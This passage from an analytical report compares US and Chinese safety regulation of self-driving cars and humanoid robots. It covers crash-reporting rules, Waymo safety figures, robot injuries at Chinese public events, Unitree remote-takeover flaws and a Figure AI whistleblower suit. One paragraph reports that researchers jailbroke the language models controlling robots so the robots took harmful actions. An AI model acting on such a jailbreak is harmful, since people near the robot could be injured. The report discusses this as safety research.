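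Its first target was crash reporting. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* loosened this requirement from 16 June 2025. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash instead of one, according to Mayer Brown's *DOT and NHTSA Announce Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2025). A Federal Register notice of May 2026 lists the other changes. Reports of less severe crashes are due monthly, companies must report minor crashes involving self-driving systems only above a damage threshold, and they need not send duplicate or empty reports. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* concludes that the order's basic structure survived, although some duties became much lighter. Some people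 had expected NHTSA to repeal the order.

Most of the reports NHTSA gave up were probably of little use. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reviewed the reports on Level 4 cars from July 2021 to December 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. The 1,692 records covered only 977 separate incidents. Of the 736 that were real crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, 78% were too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police. Teoh and colleagues welcome the damage threshold because it would spare researchers much of the work of sorting such records.

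The extra four days are more of a loss, because the regulator may not know about a crash at once, as the company does. Every car in a fleet may run the same faulty software, and at its spring 2026 pace the robotaxi company Waymo drives more than two million miles in four days.

The framework also opened an exemption programme to American-built vehicles, where previously only imports could use it. The programme covers cars that don't meet federal vehicle standards, many of which assume a human driver. The Automotive Service Association's *Federal government announces less stringent rules for autonomous vehicles* (2025) gives the example of windscreen wipers, which a car with nobody at the wheel may not need. The journalist David Shepardson describes the programme as exempting some self-driving vehicles "from all safety requirements", but NHTSA can still attach conditions and pursue defects.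 The programme itself doesn't distinguish between waiving an obsolete requirement, such as wipers, and waiving a rule that still protects passengers in a crash.

In June 2025 the department also promised quicker decisions on a different exemption, Part 555, which lets a maker sell a limited number of non-compliant vehicles. Applying will still take substantial work, according to Sidley's *Department of Transportation Announces a Streamlined Regulatory Exemption Process for Autonomous Vehicles*.

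### The bills of 2026

Congress has considered going further with new federal safety requirements. The SELF DRIVE Act would require each maker to write a safety case, a documented argument that its system is safe enough, covering the hardware, the software and how the car deals with pedestrians and cyclists. FenderBender's *House Hearing Debates Autonomous Vehicles and Data Access Issues* (2026) reports that the draft would also create a national crash database and require companies to report their mileage every quarter.

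Other parts of the bill are looser than current practice. The draft gave companies 20 days after a crash to report it, or 7 days after they learned of it. The version introduced in February 2026 extended these limits to 30 and 10 days, according to FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs*, and a police report alone no longer triggered a crash report. FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking*, which covers the draft, says the new data store would replace NHTSA's order. If that is still the plan, companies could have 30 days to report a serious crash instead of five. The bill would also let companies charge for carrying passengers and freight while still testing, and would stop states from banning automated driving systems.

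The bill's sponsor, Bob Latta, argued that it would help America lead "especially as we compete with China", according to Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*. The bill advanced by 12 votes to 11. Fox attributes the vote to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, but that committee has more than 50 members, so presumably one of its subcommittees held the vote.

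A separate bill on driverless lorries, the BUILD America 250 Act, had far more support. The House transportation committee approved it by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May 2026. Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* describes the bill, though its title is misleading because the full House hadn't voted. Manufacturers would have to show that a driverless lorry is at least as safe as one with a human driver, and a person would have to be on board when it carried hazardous materials or mainly children.

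| American measure | Status | Effect on safety requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Five days instead of one to report serious crashes | in force | lowers a reporting requirement |
| Damage threshold for minor crashes | in force | lowers a reporting requirement, mostly for scrapes |
| No duplicate or empty reports | in force | removes an obsolete requirement |
| Exemption programme open to US-built cars | in force | waives vehicle standards, some of them obsolete |
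| Faster Part 555 decisions | announced in June 2025 | speeds up approval |
| SELF DRIVE Act | introduced in the House | adds safety cases and mileage reports, loosens crash reporting and limits state rules |
| BUILD America 250 Act | approved in committee | adds a safety case for driverless lorries |

### China after the Xiaomi crash

On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7, an electric saloon, hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, killing three university students. According to Xiaomi, its Level 2 system had been driving at 116 km/h as the car approached roadworks. The system warned of an obstacle, the driver took over, and the car struck the barrier a few seconds later at about 97 km/h. At 116 km/h a car covers 32 metres every second, so a warning a few seconds before impact leaves even an attentive driver little room to stop.

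In April the industry ministry, MIIT, called carmakers to a meeting. According to press accounts, it told them not to advertise driver assistance as "autonomous" or "smart" driving, not to use customers to test unfinished features, and to get approval before changing these systems by remote software update. Requiring approval can delay safety repairs, since a remote update is also the quickest way to fix a dangerous fault.

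Carmakers had been competing hard on these points. In February 2025 BYD, China's largest maker of electric cars, began putting driver assistance into even its cheapest models at no extra charge, which gave its competitors a reason to promise more. If only one company had toned down its advertising, it could have lost buyers, but the ministry's instructions applied to all carmakers.

Two mandatory standards followed. The first covers Level 2 systems and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). It sets requirements for single-lane systems, multi-lane systems and those that follow a navigation route, as well as for data recording and user training. Xinhua's Chinese-language report adds that assessors will use track tests, road tests and document checks. About 70% of new passenger cars in China in 2026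 have had some form of this technology, so the standard will reach most of the market, but not until 21 months after the crash.

The second standard covers Levels 3 and 4 and applies from 1 July 2027. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* reports that a system must be at least as safe as "a competent and attentive human driver". Makers must test in simulation, on closed tracks and on roads, and assessors will review each safety case and run tests to confirm it. The 2024 version was only a recommendation. The 18 carmakers that helped draft the new one include Xiaomi, Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Nissan and Volkswagen.

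China kept opening its roads to automated cars at the same time. In December 2025 MIIT approved the country's first two Level 3 car models for trials on designated roads in Beijing and Chongqing. Global Times also counts more than 20,000 testing and demonstration licences and over 57,000 km of test roads. China has therefore tightened its rules on what companies may sell and claim without slowing its push towards higher automation. But Newly Possible's *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* lists five later standards that are voluntary, which MIIT published in November 2026 on roadside computing and vehicle-network security.

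### How safe the driverless cars are

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, has by far the best published record. Teoh and colleagues compared about 50 million miles its cars drove without a driver, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, with about 222 billion miles of human driving in the same areas between 2021 and 2024. They left out motorways, which Waymo's driverless cars didn't use at the time.

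Counting crashes the same way for both groups was hard because companies had to report almost any contact, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. The three researchers read each company report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. On that basis, Waymo had 64 crashes, or 68% fewer per mile than human drivers, with a margin of error from 60% to 75%. It had 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was very small, Waymo's rate was about 3% higher than human drivers'.

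Waymo's own analysis is larger, covering 271.3 million driverless miles in five areas to June 2026. It adjusts the crash figures for human drivers to account for unreported injury crashes and for the streets Waymo uses. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths (about three instead of about 58).

In Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), some critics argue that comparing new cars full of sensors with the average car on the road mostly proves the value of automatic braking. An insurance study published by Waymo, *Do autonomous vehicles outperform latest-generation human-driven vehicles?* (2024), partly answers this objection. It compared claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with claims for recent human-driven cars that have modern safety features.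 *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the study as finding that Waymo's injury claims were still 90% lower.

| Analysis | Done by | Driverless miles | Comparison group | Result for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | IIHS | about 50 million, 2021–2024 | all human drivers in the same areas | 68% fewer crashes, 81% fewer injury crashes |
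| Safety data to June 2026 | Waymo | 271.3 million | human drivers, adjusted for unreported injury crashes and for location | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer serious ones |
| Insurance claims study | published by Waymo | 25.3 million | recent human-driven cars | 86% fewer property claims, 90% fewer injury claims |

The two estimates of the reduction in injury crashes, 81% and 82%, are close, but the rates behind them differ. Waymo puts the human rate at 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.49. Waymo also counts more of its own cars' crashes as injury crashes, at 0.67 per million miles against 0.28. Comparing Waymo's higher rate for its own cars with the lower human rate gives the least favorable result, which is still 55% fewer injury crashes. This is only a rough check because the cities and years don't match exactly, but the advantage looks too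 large to be explained by differences in method.

Waymo's lower injury rate comes partly from empty cars, since nearly half its vehicles in the IIHS sample had nobody inside to be hurt. The sample is also too small to show anything about deaths. At the human rate in that study, 50 million miles would produce about 1.1 fatal crashes on average, so Waymo would have a one-in-three chance of having none even if it were no safer than human drivers. Quartz (2026) also notes that the cars keep to urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

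Beating the average driver is also a modest aim, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues say that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't make a service "safe". China's standard for Levels 3 and 4 is stricter as written, since its benchmark is the performance of an attentive driver. In 2022 Waymo published simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in which its system avoided more collisions than a model of an attentive driver, but the crash rates from real roads aren't compared with those of attentive drivers.

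Waymo shows no sign of having become less safe as the rivalry grew. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an early study, covering 7.1 million miles, that found 80% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers, almost the same as the latest figure. But Waymo is only one company, and perhaps an unusually careful one. Its cars also had little need for the 2025 exemptions because they still have steering wheels and wipers.

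### What each country publishes

NHTSA publishes individual crash reports, though companies can black out parts of the descriptions and have sometimes blacked out all of them. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts 50 crashes serious enough to report to the police involving General Motors' Cruise and 10 involving Amazon's Zoox. Without mileage, which NHTSA doesn't require companies to report, outsiders can't tell whether these numbers are good or bad. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* covers every company that files reports, but it compares only the kinds of crash, not crash rates.

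For China, by contrast, Global Times gives a national total of more than 220 million km (about 137 million miles) of testing but no crash count. China doesn't appear to have a public database of crashes by company. The new rules on data recording should help investigators reconstruct accidents, but they don't require anyone to release the results. Public records therefore can't establish whether Chinese robotaxis are safer than American ones.

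Even the American method won't last in its present form, because three researchers can't keep reading every crash report by hand as mileage grows. Waymo added about 50 million miles between March and June 2026, as many as in the whole IIHS sample. The quarterly mileage reports in the SELF DRIVE Act would help more than anything in Duffy's framework.

### Rivalry or visible deaths

Duffy's speech is the clearest case so far of an official citing China while loosening a safety-related rule, but it is weaker evidence that China caused the change. Latta had introduced earlier versions of his bill in 2017 and 2021, and the Trump administration was also cutting regulations in fields where China hardly matters. Officials who already wanted lighter rules may have found the race with China a persuasive argument for loosening them. So far, the looser rules have led to fewer and later crash reports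 and easier exemptions, but they have not given cars permission to drive less safely.

Visible injuries have had a stronger effect on American companies than on federal rules. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a woman whom another car had thrown into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, and NHTSA later penalised the company for not reporting the crash fully. Uber and Cruise both eventually gave up their programmes. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Federal crash investigators opened a case, and the House panel advanced the SELF DRIVE Act the next month.

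This makes the bill's limits on states more important than they look. After the Cruise crash, California acted first by suspending the company's permits. The bill would forbid states to prohibit automated driving "in whole or in part", and courts would probably have to decide whether California could still suspend a company's permits.

Deaths clearly influenced policy in China, but the Xiaomi crash seems to have sped up and toughened a policy that was already under way. MIIT and the market regulator had issued a notice tightening control of approvals, recalls and software updates at the end of February 2025, a month before the crash. *China drafts new safety standards for autonomous driving systems* (2026), an article on a Malaysian motoring site, links the draft for Levels 3 and 4 to accidents, some of them fatal. The ministry says the industry needs a safety baseline as it grows. In either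 case, China raised its requirements while competing with the United States, which is the opposite of what a race to the bottom predicts. It also had a commercial reason to do so, since more crashes like Xiaomi's could have hurt sales across the industry.

Rivalry has had a much clearer effect on which cars Americans can buy. A Senate committee approved a ban on certain Chinese vehicles in July 2026, and Roll Call's *Bill to ban certain Chinese cars approved by Senate panel* (2026) quotes the bill's sponsor calling them a "massive national security threat". Li's *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban* (2026) reports that the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, wanted substantial changes. By December, leading members of both parties and both chambers had agreed on a ban, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral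 Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026). A ban also weakens the argument for approving self-driving cars quickly at home. If Chinese robotaxis can't enter the United States, they can't gain American passengers from slower approval there, though American companies might still lose customers in other countries.

### What cars have and robots lack

California could stop Cruise because the company needed a permit to operate. Chinese cities license robotaxi trials too. A theme park that buys a humanoid robot generally needs no such permit, so officials have none to withdraw after an accident.

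Cars also have to meet binding standards, and regulators can order recalls. After the San Francisco crash, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. Humanoids have no binding standard of their own in either country, and American recall powers may cover only home robots.

The third difference is that more information is available about the safety of self-driving cars than of humanoids. A car crash can leave a company report, a police report and an insurance claim, which researchers can check against each other. There are no comparable records when a humanoid knocks over a visitor. Researchers can also compare self-driving cars with human drivers, who do the same job on the same streets and whose total mileage the government estimates. The equivalent for humanoids would be to compare injuries per hour spent near people with the rate for humans doing the same work, such as shop assistants, who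 very rarely knock customers over.

China's identity system for humanoid robots could work like car registration, but it would also need to record injuries and operating hours to be useful for measuring safety. American regulators did not require companies to report mileage in their 2021 crash-reporting order, and five years later Waymo is still the only robotaxi company whose crash rate outsiders can calculate.

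## Injuries and security flaws in robots already in use

American regulators keep a register of self-driving car crashes, but neither the US nor China seems to keep a similar register for humanoid robots. Most of what outsiders know about the harm humanoids do therefore comes from Chinese news reports. According to those reports, humanoids injured at least four people at public events in China between November 2025 and June 2026, and a robot dog injured another person.

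### Five injuries at public events

*5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), from the magazine China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊), covers the injuries in Xiangyang and Chengdu. The state newspapers Legal Daily and People's Daily describe those in Linyi and Wuhan. Several outlets, including Taiwan's Liberty Times, reported the one in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang.

| When and where | Harm | What controlled the robot | Safeguards at the scene |
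|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025, science museum in Xiangyang | girl of 5 lost four teeth and needed three stitches in her face | an operator, who made an error | no barrier, cordon or attendant |
| February 2026, shopping centre in Chengdu | elderly spectator fell and had soft-tissue bruising | a preset route, which the robot left | no barrier |
| March 2026, shopping centre in Linyi | boy hurt by a robot's leg, severity not reported | a martial arts routine | cordon and repeated warnings, but the boy crossed the line |
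| 1 June 2026, amusement park in Urumqi | boy of about 6 kicked in the abdomen, no serious injury | reportedly the park's manager | no cordon |
| June 2026, outside a robot shop in Wuhan | girl of 2 hurt on the forehead by a robot dog | another child, according to the family | no fence, and no warning according to the family |

The girl in Xiangyang had the worst injuries. Her kindergarten class was visiting the museum while staff rehearsed a robot show that hadn't yet opened. The museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance and pressed the wrong control. The company running the exhibits identified the robot as a Unitree. The operator was still in training, and the girl's family repeatedly asked for proof of qualifications but received none. The museum formally opened its humanoid exhibit a month after the accident, according to museum social media posts found by Yangcheng Evening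 News. The case attracted wide attention only in August 2026, when the company settled with the family on undisclosed terms.

In Linyi, four humanoids were performing on a stage behind a cordon, and staff kept telling spectators to stay back. But according to the rental company, the robot that hit the boy couldn't stop its routine once it had received the command to start. Cutting the power would also have been dangerous, because a balancing robot falls over without it. A routine designed so that it can end early in a standing pose would avoid both dangers, and a better fence is no substitute for it.

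Nobody has established exactly why the robot in Urumqi kicked the boy, according to *Incident 1536* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm from AI. The entry identifies the robot only as "likely" a Unitree G1. The operator may have mistimed the move, or the boy may have stepped too close. According to *宇树科技︱机械人新疆「卖武」失手 Side Kick踢低男童︱有片* (2026), from the Hong Kong news site 星岛头条, the boy's parent said that the police had dealt with the matter and the child was fine, but that staff at the scene did nothing. The park then posted a video of the robot wearing a joking apology and advertised martial arts shows all day.

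A G1 humanoid robot weighs about 70 pounds (32 kg), and its joints can produce more than 100 newton metres of torque, according to figures quoted in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026). At the end of a 0.6 m leg, that torque produces a steady push of about 170 newtons, equal to the weight of a 17 kg load. A swinging leg can hit harder than this.

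Nobody has shown that an AI model was choosing the actions of any of these five robots. An operator, a child or a preset routine controlled them, though the reports don't explain why the robot in Chengdu left its route. The injuries therefore provide little evidence of how safe humanoids will be when vision-language-action (VLA) models control them, which worries many engineers most.

Some accidents damaged only property. In December 2025 a humanoid lost its balance on a red carpet outside a Hangzhou restaurant and smashed a drinks machine. In May 2026 an operator at a Wuhan school touched the wrong control, and a robot fell while getting up and broke its camera. Either robot could have injured a child standing nearby. Legal Daily learned of both accidents from the robot rental industry.

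News outlets report much less about workplaces. Few humanoids work in factories so far, and an injury inside a factory is less likely to end up on video. Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* describes a humanoid that kicked its developer at a demonstration in China in September 2026 without hurting him, but gives no cause. Perlo and colleagues cite several reports of more injuries at industrial sites after AI-controlled robots arrived. Those reports aren't about humanoids, and injuries at an automated site can also rise because people have to work faster.

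### How the shows are run

A robot operator at an amusement park told 中国新闻周刊 that anyone who could afford a humanoid robot could put on shows with it. One leading maker cut its price to 99,000 yuan (roughly $14,000) in 2025, and some newer models cost less than a tenth of that. A former rental worker told the business news outlet Yicai that operators need no licence, unlike drone pilots, and that a quick learner can master the controls in an hour or two.

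The same park operator has set his own inexpensive precautions. Only four trained people may control the robots, a second person watches for danger, and staff move the audience back before any large movement. The robots may not make fast movements while interacting with children. But he told the magazine that nobody in the trade knew what would count as compliance, because there was no common standard.

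Zhou Di, an engineer on a government expert panel, told Yicai that mature safety techniques exist, but many robot shows don't limit the robots' force and range of movement because that would spoil the effect. He added that robots can't be relied on to notice people in a crowd, where bodies block their sensors and children run unpredictably. Emergency stop buttons may be out of reach, or held by someone who hasn't practised using them.

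Robots were already involved in accidents with bystanders in 2016. At a trade fair in Shenzhen that year, an exhibitor's employee pressed "forward" instead of "back", and a robot drove into a glass panel whose fragments cut a visitor's ankle. The robot's face cover was open, which switched off the sensors that should have detected the obstacle. In the same year, an American security robot made by Knightscope ran over a small child in a shopping centre in California. Both robots moved on wheels. Robots with legs can also kick people or fall on them.

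### Security flaws in Unitree's robots

Two independent security researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, found the best-known flaws in Unitree's robots. In March 2025 they published their findings on the Go1, an early four-legged model with a remote-access service called CloudSail. Anyone with the right digital key could take full control of a Go1 remotely. Unitree said that hackers had obtained the key illegally, that it had since replaced the key and shut the service down, and that its newer robots were not affected. These steps dealt with the immediate danger, but Unitree's response didn't explain why it had sold robots with a remote-access service without telling customers.

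UniPwn, which Makris and Finisterre published in September 2025, was more serious because it affected robots still on sale. According to the security news site The Hacker News, it consisted of four catalogued flaws and gave attackers full control of the computers inside two four-legged Unitree models, the Go2 and B2, and two humanoids, the G1 and H1. An infected robot could also infect others nearby over Bluetooth. Makris and Finisterre said they had contacted Unitree months earlier and that the company had stopped replying. After they published, Unitree said it had finished most of the fixes and would send them to customers soon. Outsiders can't easily tell how many robots in use have received them.

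In the third case, in early 2026, a researcher found that he could access the camera feeds, microphones and floor plans of thousands of household robots. The Hacker News doesn't name him or the maker, but the details match the work of Sammy Azdoufal, who was trying to steer his own DJI vacuum cleaner and found that he had access to about 7,000 others. DJI, a Chinese company best known for drones, said it had already discovered the problem itself and fixed it with automatic updates in February. The flaw mainly threatened privacy, because a vacuum cleaner can do little physical harm.

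The Federal Communications Commission relied on all three findings when it restricted new foreign-made robots in July 2026, though its documents identified no confirmed campaign of attacks on robots in use. The findings show that outsiders could take over these machines, but no injury from a takeover has been documented. People could still be hurt, because a G1 can kick as hard under an intruder's control as under its owner's, and the intruder may be in another building.

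Robots can also cause harm without having a flaw. Seoul Shinmun reports that in October 2026 police in Cologne detained two youths, aged 16 and 19, on suspicion of steering a 1.2 m humanoid to grope a teenage girl while they broadcast it online. The robot apparently followed its operators' commands, so a limit on touching strangers might have protected the girl in a way that better balance or encryption would not.

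### Are American robots any better?

Researchers have found comparable flaws in American robots. In 2022 the security company Cynerio reported five vulnerabilities in hospital delivery robots made by Aethon, a Pittsburgh company. An attacker could have steered the robots, watched through their cameras and interfered with deliveries of medicine. Aethon worked with Cynerio to fix the vulnerabilities. In 2017 the security firm IOActive found nearly 50 problems across robots from several countries, including some made by the American company Rethink Robotics. Weak security was therefore common among robot makers before talk of a humanoid race began.

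A robot's nationality is also hard to assign when its parts come from several countries. In 2024 Alexander Robey and others showed that they could make robots take harmful actions by jailbreaking the language models that controlled them. One of the robots was a Chinese Go2 running an OpenAI model, and another was a wheeled robot from the Canadian company Clearpath. A buyer who replaced the Go2 with an American robot running the same model would still have had the same weakness.

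The shortage of published flaws in American humanoids is little evidence of their security, because independent researchers test the robots they can get, and most of those are Chinese. A Go2 costs about as much as a good laptop, whereas Boston Dynamics launched its four-legged Spot at about $75,000, and an outsider can't simply order an Atlas or an Optimus. Chinese companies also make nearly all the world's humanoids, so they would probably account for most of the known flaws even if every maker were equally careless.

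Chinese rules further distort the comparison. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days, and researchers generally may not publish the details before a fix is available. The ministry may therefore know of flaws in Unitree's robots that the public does not. The United States has no such general reporting requirement and relies on companies and researchers to disclose flaws voluntarily.

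A fair comparison of Chinese and American robots would have one team test the same number of each, for the same time and with the same methods. Until someone funds that, the better evidence may be how companies respond to reports of flaws. The researchers who found the flaws say Unitree handled the UniPwn report badly and Aethon handled Cynerio's report well. But one case from each country doesn't show that American makers are generally more responsive.

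### The missing denominator

As with driverless cars, an injury count must be divided by a measure of exposure to give a rate. For these robots, that measure is hours spent near people, which nobody publishes. Five injuries could therefore reflect a high rate or a low one, as some hypothetical numbers show.

| | Robots | Hours near people per robot | Total hours | Injuries | Injuries per million hours |
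|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10,000 | 100 | 1 million | 10 | 10 |
| Second year, robots used as before | 40,000 | 100 | 4 million | 20 | 5 |
| Second year, most new robots kept in laboratories | 40,000 | 25 | 1 million | 20 | 20 |

If the number of robots in use quadruples in a year and injuries double, the injury rate per hour that robots spend near people could have either halved or doubled. It has halved if the new robots spend as much time near people as the old ones, and doubled if most of the new ones sit in laboratories, away from people. Shipment figures don't include time spent near people, so they can't be used to calculate this rate.

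Changes in reporting can mislead just as badly. Suppose robots injure 100 people in the first year and newspapers report 10 of the injuries. In the second year robots injure only 40 people, but journalists look harder after a famous accident and report 20. Reported injuries have doubled even though actual injuries have fallen by 60%. Something like this may be happening in China, since the Xiangyang injury of November 2025 attracted wide notice only after several other accidents had been in the news.

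Public databases have the same weakness because they start from press coverage. The AI Incident Database holds 27 reports about the American security robot of 2016 and five about the kick in Urumqi, which reflects how much attention each received. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs another catalogue, which includes *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025), a machine-written summary of a widely shared clip. Adding up such entries would measure what people share online rather than how often incidents happen.

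Rental figures give a rough indication of how fast exposure is growing. China had 153,000 companies connected with robot rental by April 2026, according to Legal Daily. Yicai cites a market research firm's estimate that the rental market was worth about 1 billion yuan in 2025 and would exceed 10 billion in 2026. If hours of use also rose tenfold, injuries could increase ninefold and the shows would still have become slightly safer per hour. But hours would have grown faster than the market if rental prices fell along with the price of robots, and more slowly if much of the money came from other kinds of robot.

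Even with perfect records of how much the robots were used, there would be too few injuries to show whether one maker's robots were safer than another's. If four were the complete count of humanoid injuries over those months, the true average for the same amount of use could still be anywhere from about one to ten, because of chance variation. Comparing makers would require a much larger count or much longer records.

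### What companies have to report

Neither country seems to require injury reports specifically for humanoids. American employers must report a worker's death to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) within eight hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or a stay in hospital within 24 hours. Companies that make, import or sell consumer products must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning about a defect that could create a substantial hazard. If a rented robot kicked a visitor in an American museum, probably neither rule would apply. Neither agency collects data on how many hours robots are used.

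China has similar general reporting duties. Under a 2007 regulation, the head of a business must report a workplace accident to the local authorities within an hour, and recall rules that took effect in 2020 require companies to report consumer goods that have caused or might cause death or serious injury. Both mainly cover serious harm, so bruises and lost milk teeth might not count. Experts quoted by 中国新闻周刊 want a separate duty to report robot accidents in shops, parks and schools, and a safety assessment before robots may operate there.

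Local governments in China have begun to introduce their own safety measures. A Hangzhou regulation in force since May 2026 encourages makers to give each robot a code that records its production, sale, maintenance and scrapping. The records listed by People's Daily don't include injuries or hours of use. Beijing's economic development zone is testing a special approval process for commercial robot shows, with safety officers on site and electronic fences to keep the robots in their area, according to press reports cited by Yicai.

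No official body in China issues a finding on who was responsible when a robot injures someone, the lawyer Luo Sikai told Yicai. The police do this after a road accident, but a victim of a robot injury who can't reach a settlement has to sue. The robot's logs may show whether it failed to detect a person or received the wrong command, but companies hold them. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on AI disputes that helps victims who sue by allowing them to ask a court to collect evidence they can't obtain themselves, but it won't produce statistics on injuries.

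Insurers might eventually produce injury rates, because they need them to set prices. For now they have almost no claims history, and makers may not want to share their data. Staff at one insurer told Yicai that it negotiates cover case by case. China's first insurance payout for a robot of this kind, in April 2026, was 5,976.87 yuan (less than $900), after a rented machine fell over. Most of the rental companies that Legal Daily interviewed didn't know how to buy such a policy.

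### Who pays for an accident

The reports also give some idea of how much the risk of liability encourages companies to be careful. Chinese rental companies often pay the whole cost of an accident to keep their customers, and in Linyi the company covered the boy's medical bills. According to Luo, a robot's maker owes nothing unless there is evidence of a defect. In the two-firm game described earlier, taking care became worthwhile for the hasty firm when it expected to lose enough from an accident. With performing robots, most of that loss falls on the company operating the robot, and the maker that could have limited the robot's force may lose nothing.

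Victims can also bear part of the cost. In 2024 a delivery robot in a Chaozhou restaurant knocked over a running three-year-old and cut the child's eyebrow. The family claimed more than 10,000 yuan, but the court made the restaurant pay only half the loss because the child's guardian was also at fault. Sums this small won't change how manufacturers design robots.

American makers have more to fear from the courts. State laws often hold a manufacturer liable for a defective product without proof of negligence, and allow punitive damages. Legal 500's *Products Liability In Robotics* (2026) cites a Miami jury's award of $329 million in August 2025 over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. The article also explains that a maker can be liable for failing to warn about a danger, even if its engineering is sound. Lawsuits can also bring out internal documents, which makes them a slow and unintended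 way of reporting safety problems. However, no comparable verdict on a humanoid has shown how courts would divide the blame between a maker, a rental company and a venue.

### Carelessness without a foreign cause

These records show low safety standards in particular places, but not the average level of safety. Well-run shows rarely make the news, so the typical show may be much safer than these. Still, a robot that can kick a child in the stomach shouldn't perform martial arts a step away from children. In at least three of the four humanoid cases, no barrier separated the robot from the audience, although barriers are cheap. The security flaws were also avoidable, and strangers shouldn't be able to take over robots sold to the public.

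The rivalry with the United States is much harder to blame for these injuries and flaws. All five injuries happened in China, but most of the world's robot shows are held there. The accounts describe competition among rental companies trying to recover the price of a robot, and among organizers trying to make their shows spectacular. Nobody involved is reported to have mentioned the United States. The CloudSail service came with a robot launched in 2021, before the current contest over humanoids, and the operator's mistake in Shenzhen happened even earlier.

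US-China competition may have contributed indirectly to the risk from rented robots. According to Yicai, Unitree's performances at the Lunar New Year gala set off the rush into rentals. American executives later cited the same performances to Congress as a sign of China's progress. A display of national strength therefore helped create a trade that put kicking robots in front of children. But the gala is an entertainment programme that would have reason to feature dancing robots anyway, and the decision to do without a fence was made locally.

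The government's June 2026 deployment drive, which encourages companies to rent out humanoids as a service, can't have caused any of the four humanoid injuries, because they all happened before it began. If the drive does make such accidents more frequent, that would be better evidence that state pressure reduces safety. Finding out would require records of injuries and hours of use from before and after the drive.

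## Pressure to hurry inside robot companies

If a robot maker drops a safety test to save time, its own engineers are the first to know, but very few have spoken publicly. The most detailed account comes from Robert Gruendel, who was head of product safety at Figure AI, a Californian humanoid robot maker, until the company dismissed him in September 2025.

### Gruendel's lawsuit against Figure AI

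Gruendel sued Figure in federal court in California on 21 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), his central claim is that the company rejected several of his proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly. Figure denies his allegations.

He had more than 20 years' experience in robot safety, including at Amazon. When Figure's executives offered him the job, they told him safety was a top priority, according to Mike Kalil's *'Skull-Cracking Force'* (2025). He started in October 2024 and alleges that in his first week he found no formal safety procedures, no system for reporting incidents and no process for assessing risks. The only other person responsible for workers' safety was an outside contractor who knew about chip manufacturing, not robots.

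Brett Adcock, the chief executive, and Kyle Edelberg, the chief engineer, approved Gruendel's first safety plan but told him they disliked written product requirements, according to Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*. Without a written requirement, such as a maximum force or stopping time, it is hard to show that a robot has failed a test. Another executive allegedly said of Gruendel's safety measures that Adcock "would shoot us if we did it".

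In early 2025 Figure turned from factories towards homes, and Adcock asked what it would take to put the robots there. Gruendel worried that the robots couldn't reliably detect people and hadn't completed the certifications they needed to work autonomously. He wrote a plan and called a meeting about it. By Gruendel's account, Adcock missed the meeting and ignored a shorter version of the plan.

Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that Figure also asked Gruendel to prepare a safety plan for two prospective investors, who liked it. Gruendel alleges that Edelberg then cut the plan heavily in the same month that the funding round closed. Gruendel says he told executives that this "could be interpreted as fraudulent".

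In July 2025 Gruendel tested how hard the Figure 02 robot could hit. He says it struck with 20 times the force at which a person feels pain, and he calculated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull. The claim is hard to check because the press accounts give no figure in newtons. A widely used limit for a robot pressing on someone's forehead is 130 newtons, based on the onset of pain, and 20 times that is 2,600. Laboratory studies put the force that fractures an adult skull at anywhere from about 2,000 to more than 6,000 newtons, depending on where the head is hit and with what. Twice even the lowest of these figures is about 4,000 newtons, so Gruendel's two comparisons are consistent only if he used a higher pain threshold, such as one for a brief blow to a less sensitive part of the body.

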